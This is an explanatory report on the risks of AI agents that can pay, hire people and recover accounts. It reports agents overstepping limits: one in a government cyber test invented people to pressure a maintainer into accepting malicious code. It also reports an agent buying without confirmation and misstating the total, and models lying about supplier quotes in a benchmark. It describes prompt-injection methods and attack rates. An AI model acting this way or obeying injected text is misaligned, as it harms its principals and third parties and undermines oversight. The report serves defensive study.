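# Safety risks of AI agents with access to payments, hiring platforms and account-recovery tools

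## What these agents can do and how harm arises

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions in other systems. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "pay", "post a job" or "send a reset link". An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. By 2026 agents could pay for goods, hire people through gig-work platforms, and change or recover the credentials of online accounts. A credential is anything that proves authority to a system, such as a password, card number, access token or one-time code.

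Software has paid bills and reset passwords for decades, but ordinarily by following rules that its programmers fixed in advance. An agent instead chooses each step based on the text it has received so far, which can include web pages, emails and messages from people its principal doesn't know. Most of the harm comes from giving working credentials to software that chooses its actions this way.

### The agent loop

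A language model alone produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a division of labour: the model emits a structured request, and separate software carries it out. For most tools that software is the developer's own application. Suppose a user wants printer ink for less than £40. The loop runs like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
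2. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs (here, a query to a shop's catalogue).
3. The application runs the query.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation.
5. The application sends the longer conversation back to the model, which makes its next call, perhaps to "pay". The loop normally ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

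Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some of the engineering detail matters a good deal once the agent has a card. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, so it would be wrong to picture a person watching each step. The application also resends the conversation so far with every call to the model, tool results included. A sentence that arrived in a seller's product description at the start is therefore still in the model's input when the time comes to pay. (Codex replaces very long conversations with a shorter version, which may or may not keep the sentence.)

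Some tools run on the model provider's servers. With Anthropic's web search, the model can search, read the results and search again before the developer's application receives anything. The application can still delay a payment that it processes itself, but the model will already have read the search results.

The application can add the credential at step 3. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but not the code behind the tool, so the application can withhold the card number from the model and attach it only when running "pay". An agent that has never seen the number cannot leak it, but it can still make a bad payment, because the application supplies the authority when the model requests one.

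Other arrangements put the credential closer to the model. An agent that controls a browser may work in a session where the user has already logged in, so it can press any button on the page without a password. An agent that reads a mailbox may find a one-time code in a message, which puts the code in the model's context even though the user may have wanted only help with email.

Agents can also use tools made by outside companies, which they connect to through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, which limits what a command can access. MCP tools are outside that sandbox and, as Bolin points out, have to enforce their own guardrails. A user who connects a payment tool to such an agent this way therefore relies on whatever checks the tool's maker built in.

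Confirmation is a step at which the agent stops until a person approves a specific action. It naturally belongs between the model's call and the application's execution of it, after step 2 and before step 3. Developers may have to build that pause themselves. The ready-made component described in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools when the model calls them, and the company directs developers who want human approval to write the loop by hand. An application that refuses to run "pay" without a click from the user enforces confirmation whatever the model does, whereas a line in the prompt about when to ask the user works only as long as the model follows it.

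### Why payments, hiring and account recovery belong together

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but when an agent can make payments, hire people or recover accounts, outside parties act on its output immediately. A bank moves money, a seller ships goods, a worker spends an afternoon on a task, or a website hands over control of an account. These parties usually cannot see what the principal wanted, and they proceed because the agent's credentials are valid.

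When an agent makes a commitment to an outside party, undoing it depends on that party. If an agent damages a file on its principal's computer, the principal can restore a backup without asking anyone, but a refund needs the cooperation of a seller or a bank. Nobody can return the time a hired worker has spent on an errand, and paying the worker doesn't repair any damage the errand did.

Account recovery, which lets a locked-out user regain an account, usually through a reset link or code, may be harder to reverse than a payment or a hire. Whoever gains the account can often change where future reset links are sent, and the rightful owner then has to prove their identity through the same procedure that just failed. Two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, helps only if the agent, or the person directing it, cannot get both.

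One of these powers can also help an agent gain another. An agent that recovers a shopping account may get access to a stored card, and with money it can hire people to do things that software can't, such as turn up somewhere in person.

### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and permission scope

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent act against its principal's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction even though the recruiter supplied the CV as material to judge.

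The title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never executes the input. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). According to David C, nothing inside the model marks one stretch of text as instruction and another as data. Developers can train models to favour their principal's instructions, label outside text as such, or scan for known attacks, and some of this does lower the success rate of attacks. Scanning for known phrases is the weakest of these defences, since an attacker can always reword. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection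 the way programmers fixed the database attack. This is an experienced practitioner's forecast, not a proof, but a designer about to give an agent a bank card would be unwise to assume that such a fix will arrive.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a shopping agent is allowed to spend the user's money, but a seller isn't. If text on the seller's page gets the agent to buy something the user never wanted, the seller has used the user's authority without stealing anything. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

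On that view, control should focus on what the tools permit. An agent's permission scope is the set of actions, amounts, counterparties and times for which its credential is valid. A card number that works anywhere up to the account's limit has a very wide scope. If the agent instead holds a narrow payment token, valid for one purchase under £40 at one shop before Friday, an attacker who completely controls the agent can spend at most £40 at that shop. Ordinary code checks these limits, so no wording on a web page can bypass them. A mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, is one way to write such limits down.

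David C also passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the powers one would give a stranger. This would be hard but imaginable for an email assistant. It is nearly contradictory for a shopping agent, which must read sellers' text to buy from them, because nobody would let a seller operate the buyer's card. The same problem arises for an agent that hires people and reads their replies. Such agents need to keep some authority after reading untrusted text, and the disagreement is over how much.

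### Four sources of harm

Sometimes the agent makes a mistake, such as ordering ten cases of coffee when the user asked for one. No one wanted this outcome, and the user would have refused it if asked, so asking the user to confirm looks attractive in these cases.

Sometimes the user means harm. A user could have an agent use RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people, to post an errand that looks innocent but is one step in a fraud. Asking the user to confirm the errand would not prevent this because the user would approve it, so any check has to come from the platform, the payment company or the worker.

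An outsider can also manipulate the agent. The Decoder reported that hackers got Meta's AI support tool to send them reset links for other people's Instagram accounts. Prompt injection is one method of manipulation, but there are simpler ones. A support tool that doesn't check who is asking can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, even without hidden instructions.

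Agents also sometimes overstep their instructions to finish a task. For example, an agent told to find a hotel room and ask before paying might find the last available room and pay for it without asking. Unlike in an ordinary error, the agent has understood what its principal wanted but acts without permission. In an article about an incident in its own testing, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) counts respecting the limits a model has been given as part of alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as intended.

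The four causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a bank statement shows the same unwanted payment whichever one was responsible. This matters when deciding who should pay. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced joint guidance on AI agents with its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. It also listed privilege escalation, in which a system ends up with more authority than anyone meant to grant it.

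### Agents that overstepped in a government test

Overstepping is the least familiar of these sources, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The evaluators deliberately allowed access to the live internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations.

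Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The other five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs. I would not read the 21% as a rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

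In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic after the fact, but nobody had built a monitor to watch these runs in real time.

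The causes are less clear. AISI's basic explanation is that the agents did these things to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope, which would lead any persistent problem-solver to look outside it. In others, the agent overstepped even though it had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution. The evaluators had not explicitly prohibited deceiving people or acting against them over the internet, because they had seen no clear need to with earlier models. The agents therefore crossed a limit that nobody had written down. Shopping agents usually work under unwritten limits too, because people who ask for a train ticket don't list everything they would object to.

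If the agents took the people for characters in the exercise, they made a factual error rather than overstepping. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested something close to this explanation by rebuilding the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake seems a poor explanation for those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

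No one knows how often an agent with a payment card and its normal filters would behave this way, and AISI declines to generalise beyond the test conditions. But the maintainer's approval was a confirmation step, and the agent treated it as an obstacle to work around.

The table sets the three powers against the four sources of harm. A dash does not mark a safe combination.

| Power | The agent errs | Its user means harm | An outsider manipulates it | The agent oversteps |
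|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A purchase goes wrong with no attacker present | – | A seller or web page steers the payment | The agent spends beyond what its user asked for |
| Hiring | – | A user posts a harmful errand through RentAHuman | – | – |
| Account recovery | – | – | Hackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support tool | – |

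## Payments that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can waste its principal's money without a hostile seller or hidden instruction. Whether the principal gets the money back depends partly on how the agent paid, because each payment method gives the agent a different credential and allows a different party to intervene.

### Four ways for an agent to pay

Every card payment passes through the issuer, usually the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer can decline a charge when the shop requests it, and can later open a chargeback, a procedure that takes disputed money back from the seller. A virtual or tokenised card works the same way but uses a substitute card number. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no bank, and whoever holds its private key, a secret number that signs transfers, can spend whatever is in it.

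| Route | What the agent holds | Who can stop the payment | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card saved in a browser or shop account | A logged-in session, often without the card number | The user before the final click, the issuer by declining, or the shop before it ships | Often, through a refund or chargeback |
| Virtual or tokenised card | A substitute number or token, which the issuer can restrict | The same parties, and the user can cancel the substitute in advance | As for any card |
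| Bank transfer | Access to the account, through a session or access token | The bank, before it releases the money | Sometimes, but the recipient or their bank normally has to cooperate |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The private key, or access to a service that signs with it | A co-signer if the wallet requires one, otherwise nobody | Normally only if the recipient sends the money back |

Cancelling a virtual card blocks later charges but doesn't bring back money already spent.

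OpenAI is stricter about payments that are harder to reverse. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, the company says that ChatGPT asks permission before making a purchase and that it has trained the model to refuse bank transfers. Both safeguards, as described, depend on the model behaving as trained. Other developers are connecting agents to bank accounts. In September 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent meant to run a whole company. Its tools include banking, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

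### Buying when asked only to search

Early in 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025). Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

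The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the charges.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any "significant" or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask. That word suggests there were other cases, but OpenAI gave no rate and did not explain this purchase. One unconfirmed possibility is that the model treated checking out on the second site as part of the job because Fowler had let it fill a basket on the first. If he had removed his saved cards beforehand, the same mistake would probably not have led to a payment.

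### Wrong amounts and quantities

Fowler also asked Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but the provider's page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right and also reported that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Asking for the total before paying is an easy check, though the egg purchase shows that an agent can also get a total wrong.

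Agents can also order the wrong quantity. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web that draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers while equipping the staff area, then put them on sale in the shop. The shop had only two sales assistants. A supplier may have no reason to question such an order, because it doesn't know how many people will use the toilet.

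The largest reported error of this kind involved a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, on 20 February 2026 a developer named Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers launched a token with the agent's name, and the wallet received 5% of the supply as a gift. Another stranger asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The plea was dubious but contained no hidden instruction. The agent sent him all its holdings of the token and later posted that it had meant to send $4.

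Accounts of the cause differ. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, attributes the transfer to a software bug and says the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, says the agent misinterpreted the request. A thousandfold error looks to me more like a mistake in units or a decimal point than a misunderstanding of what the man wanted, but neither account establishes this.

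The size of the loss is also uncertain. ForkLog and Sikder value the tokens at about $250,000, and the OECD summary at $441,000. A news digest, *AI trading bot accidentally sends $450,000 memecoin stash*, says the recipient made roughly $40,000 by selling them, which is plausible because a large sale of a thinly traded token can push its price down. The digest also mentions speculation that the transfer was a publicity stunt, since the token's price rose by 32% afterwards. The case is therefore weak evidence about why agents misjudge amounts, but it illustrates the last row of the table, because only the recipient could return the tokens once the transfer had gone through.

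### Accepting a contract

An agent without a card or wallet can still cost its principal money by agreeing over email to pay later. The Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV relays one such case from a March 2026 New York Times report. An American entrepreneur asked an agent to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs without his authorisation. Știrile ProTV does not report whether he paid.

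Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a smaller example in more detail. In the company's offices, an agent called Claudius ran a shop, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. A product engineer asked whether they would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither agent objected, and Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop.

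The shop's possible loss under the contract had no upper limit. At an onion price of $1.65 a pound, for example, it would have owed $400. No money would have moved on the day of signing, so a £40 limit on the payment tool would not have flagged the contract. The contract was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Another member of staff pointed this out, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

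In another incident at the shop, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius asked them to become its security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and stopped when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no way to make purchases itself, but it could still make promises. Whether such a promise binds the principal is a legal question that affects who pays for the loss.

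### Paying twice

If the connection fails after a shop charges the card but before the agent receives confirmation, trying again can look sensible to the agent, and the card may be charged twice. The standard defence is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the payment request. If the payment company receives two requests with the same label, it charges the card only once. This works only if the application reuses the label when it retries, and an agent clicking through an ordinary web checkout may have no label to send.

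During a long task, an agent could also pay twice if the software shortens the agent's conversation, as Codex does, and leaves out the earlier payment.

There is no known, well-documented case of an agent paying twice for the same order. A loosely similar report comes from Andon Market, where, according to Spider's Web, one worker said that the agent, Luna, constantly ordered candles in every possible size, scent and shape. Luna may have forgotten earlier orders, and the site does mention problems with the agent's memory, but Luna may simply have been bad at choosing stock.

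### Spending on a goal the user has dropped

A user might tell an agent to buy a concert ticket if the price falls below £80, then make other plans and forget about the instruction. Three weeks later the price falls and the agent buys the ticket exactly as instructed, wasting the user's money.

In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of Chargebacks911, uses the term "intent drift" for this kind of gap. An agent's permissions can stay valid long after the user has changed their mind, and the agent may use them with shops the user never considered. Kossmann's company sells services for handling payment disputes, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, and he gives no figures or cases. Still, the problem is plausible, because people already pay for subscriptions they have forgotten, and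 a standing instruction to an agent covers more kinds of purchase than a subscription does.

### Why a valid payment can be unintended

When a shop requests a card payment, the issuer checks that the credential is valid and the account has enough credit, and usually looks for signs of fraud. Fraud checks are mainly meant to catch strangers using the card, through signs such as an unfamiliar device or a new shipping address. The agent bought Fowler's eggs through his Instacart account, with his card, for delivery to his home. The total was an amount people often spend on groceries, so the issuer could not tell from these details that he had asked the agent only to search.

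Fowler had given Operator access to his account but asked it to do something narrower than that access allowed, and the payment system could check only the access. When people shop for themselves, the difference between access and instructions rarely matters, because the person who logs in also decides to buy. Fowler said he hadn't thought about his saved cards when he gave Operator his logins.

Tighter permissions can prevent some unwanted purchases, but not all. A £40 limit at one supermarket would still have allowed the egg purchase. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare a record of what Fowler had asked for with what Operator bought. Kossmann argues for records that show both what the user authorised and how the agent used that authority. The agent's own summary wouldn't be enough, since Operator's reported total was wrong by nearly $12.

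The seller and the bank may not know that an agent was involved. Știrile ProTV reports that six banks in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Australia have asked for a requirement to disclose an agent's involvement in each transaction. They also warned that customers don't know whom to contact if an agent loses their money.

### Project Vend and Andon Market

Individual cases become public because something went wrong, so they reveal little about how often agents spend money sensibly. Experiments in which an agent runs a business for weeks or months are more informative, though the agents had human help.

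In the first phase of Project Vend, which ran for about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and asked it not to order far more than the storage space could hold. Claudius lost money by selling below cost and giving discounts, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. It also invented an account on the payment app Venmo, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*. An agent can therefore lose money that customers owe its principal as well as money it spends.

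For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had a browser for comparing suppliers. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It is unclear how much the newer models contributed, because the company also changed the tools and prompts, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

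Adding Seymour Cash as a supervisor helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This is a reason to doubt that a second copy of a model can do a human approver's job. The company suspects that many of the errors came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as a kind friend might.

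Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setup in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters tried hard to talk it into giving things away, so the result reflects manipulation as well as poor judgement.

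Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market and gave Luna, the AI agent running the shop, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Some of Luna's spending went as planned. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions "large unnecessary orders" in the first two weeks.

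By September 2026 the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would explain most of the fall if the rent came out of Luna's budget, so the $40,000 isn't a reliable measure of losses from bad payments. The SFGate reporter also found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, so the shop isn't a clean test of what an agent does with a card when nobody is checking.

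Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a lease, a budget and full operational authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a cheerful account of the café's first two weeks, but that is too short a time to tell whether it makes money.

### Vending-Bench

Tests in real shops are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final bank balance across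 five runs.

In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The gap between the two Claude models is well within Andon Labs' margin of error. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, about four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

These scores make some earlier failures look dated. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, paid a supplier before receiving the order details, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, about half of GPT-6 Astra's later result. Progress hasn't been steady, however. Claude Fable 5 scored below the older Opus 4.7 and, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, lied to a supplier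 about a competitor's lower quote.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 did something similar, inventing supplier bids during the run that set the $11,182 record. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the misconduct happened instead in Vending-Bench Arena, a separate competition in which several agents run machines at the same location. Opus 5 finished second in that round, with about $7,000.

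The benchmark scores only the final balance, so a profitable lie would raise an agent's score. It also leaves out most of the errors that cost Fowler $31. The simulated owner sets one goal at the start, never changes it, and offers no help for the rest of the year. Overpaying or buying the wrong stock will lower an agent's balance, but the simulation doesn't test whether an agent makes a purchase when the user only asked it to look.

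## Sellers and web pages that steer an agent's payment

When an agent pays a bill, it takes the payee, amount and account number from the bill. Whoever wrote the bill therefore has some control over the payment, and so does a seller whose listing the agent reads before buying. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, without having to contact the agent or its principal.

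### How a bill or listing redirects a payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill saved in their files, and an attacker has added a sentence to the bill.

1. The model calls a tool that opens the file.
2. The application adds the bill to the conversation, along with the attacker's sentence, which gives a different account as the one to pay.
3. The model treats the sentence as part of its job and calls "pay" with the attacker's account number.
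4. The application attaches the credential and sends the payment, which the bank accepts as a valid request from its customer.

An attacker can change the amount or the item in the same way. A seller might use a product page to get the agent to buy a more expensive model or add a warranty. The instruction doesn't have to mention payment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hotel listing with an instruction to always select that hotel. The user did ask for a hotel, the hotel exists and the price is correct, so nothing about the booking looks wrong afterwards.

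The model may obey the attacker's sentence because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, as David C explained. Payments add another difficulty because the user wants the agent to act on some of what the bill contains. A genuine bill may include a notice that the supplier has changed banks, and the wording alone can't show whether such a notice is true. So even a model that could perfectly separate the user's words from the bill's would have to decide which account number to trust. A careful bookkeeper would phone the supplier on a number already on file. Companies still lose money to criminals who send invoices with altered bank details, even when no language model is involved.

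### AgentDojo's banking tasks

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a benchmark that runs agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals. One user task is to pay a bill stored as a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 attack cases.

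After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank's records to determine whether the money moved. This is more reliable than using a second language model to judge the run, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The main attack was a generic message, written as if it came from the user, with a request that the agent do another task first. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.7% of cases across all four settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 33.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 8.4%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried.

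Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they still usefully show how much the result depended on the attack. Three simpler wordings each succeeded less than 6% of the time against GPT-4o, while choosing the best wording for each case raised the rate to nearly 58%. A developer who had tested only the simpler wordings would have concluded that GPT-4o was fairly safe.

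One defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5% by having the model choose the tools it would need before reading any outside text, then removing its access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would then be unable to send one. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Bill payment has this problem because the agent needs a tool that transfers money, and an attacker can get it to use the same tool to send money elsewhere.

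Researchers still use the benchmark, which now has more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) reuses the 144 banking cases, but has a language model analyse why attacks failed. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who learns from failure in this way.

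### How to read a published attack rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 4.7% per attempt, this gives about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

The 4.7% was measured in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports it as the success rate for a single strong attack, rising to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower than the formula's because the attempts aren't independent. If fifty attacks have failed in a scenario, the next will probably fail too. Even so, repeated attacks succeeded in most cases against a model that looked robust on one attempt.

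Later results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The setting can therefore matter as much as the model, so results from coding environments are poor evidence about an agent that makes purchases through a graphical interface.

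Developers also count successes differently. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts against its browser agent in each test environment and reported the share of individual attacks that worked. For Opus 4.5, that share was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These figures don't show how many environments had at least one successful attack.

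### Browser and computer-use agents in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports both counts. In the browser test, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and could optimise its attacks directly against those scenarios.

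The two tests also used different safeguards. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines probes with a second program that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. In the table, each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success. All the models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned at length before acting.

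| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
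| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |

The browser results with auto mode are very good, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on them, though it also recalls OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what agents encounter online, but Anthropic selected them by hand. The company calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could study auto mode and revise their attacks to get past it.

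The browser test also leaves out a common configuration, in which probes run without auto mode. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the test, always runs probes, but auto mode is optional. Anthropic compared the bare model with Cowork's safest setting, so the table doesn't measure the protection users have without auto mode.

Probes alone did much less in the computer-use test. For Opus 4.8, they cut the share of successful attempts by less than a third, and the attacker succeeded in eight scenarios instead of seven. This suggests that much of auto mode's protection comes from blocking dangerous actions, although the tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

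Successful attacks also cluster in particular scenarios. Opus 5's 0.54% attack success rate in computer use amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded there about once in every 13 tries, but failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other 13 scenarios. If that one scenario were a company's invoice system, the average would greatly understate the company's risk.

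To compare Opus 5 with other developers' models, Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several AI companies. Its 28 scenarios cover harms that include unintended financial transactions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures were 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacks on Meta's Muse Spark succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The attacks came from a fixed set of 1,130 and did not adapt to the model being tested.

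Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and outsiders have few published figures to compare it with. When VentureBeat compared safety documents around the release of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI had published one injection score, which covered only known attacks on connectors (links between its models and outside services). Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

A scammer may not need many attempts on one person because, as Anthropic points out, one page can reach every agent that visits it. An attack that works 0.2% of the time would succeed about 200 times in 100,000 visits. But Anthropic's test attackers had advantages that a scammer usually lacks, since they knew the scenarios in advance and nobody shut them down after repeated failures. The rates also don't measure financial loss, because most of the attacks had other aims and a bank or payment company might have stopped some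 of the payments.

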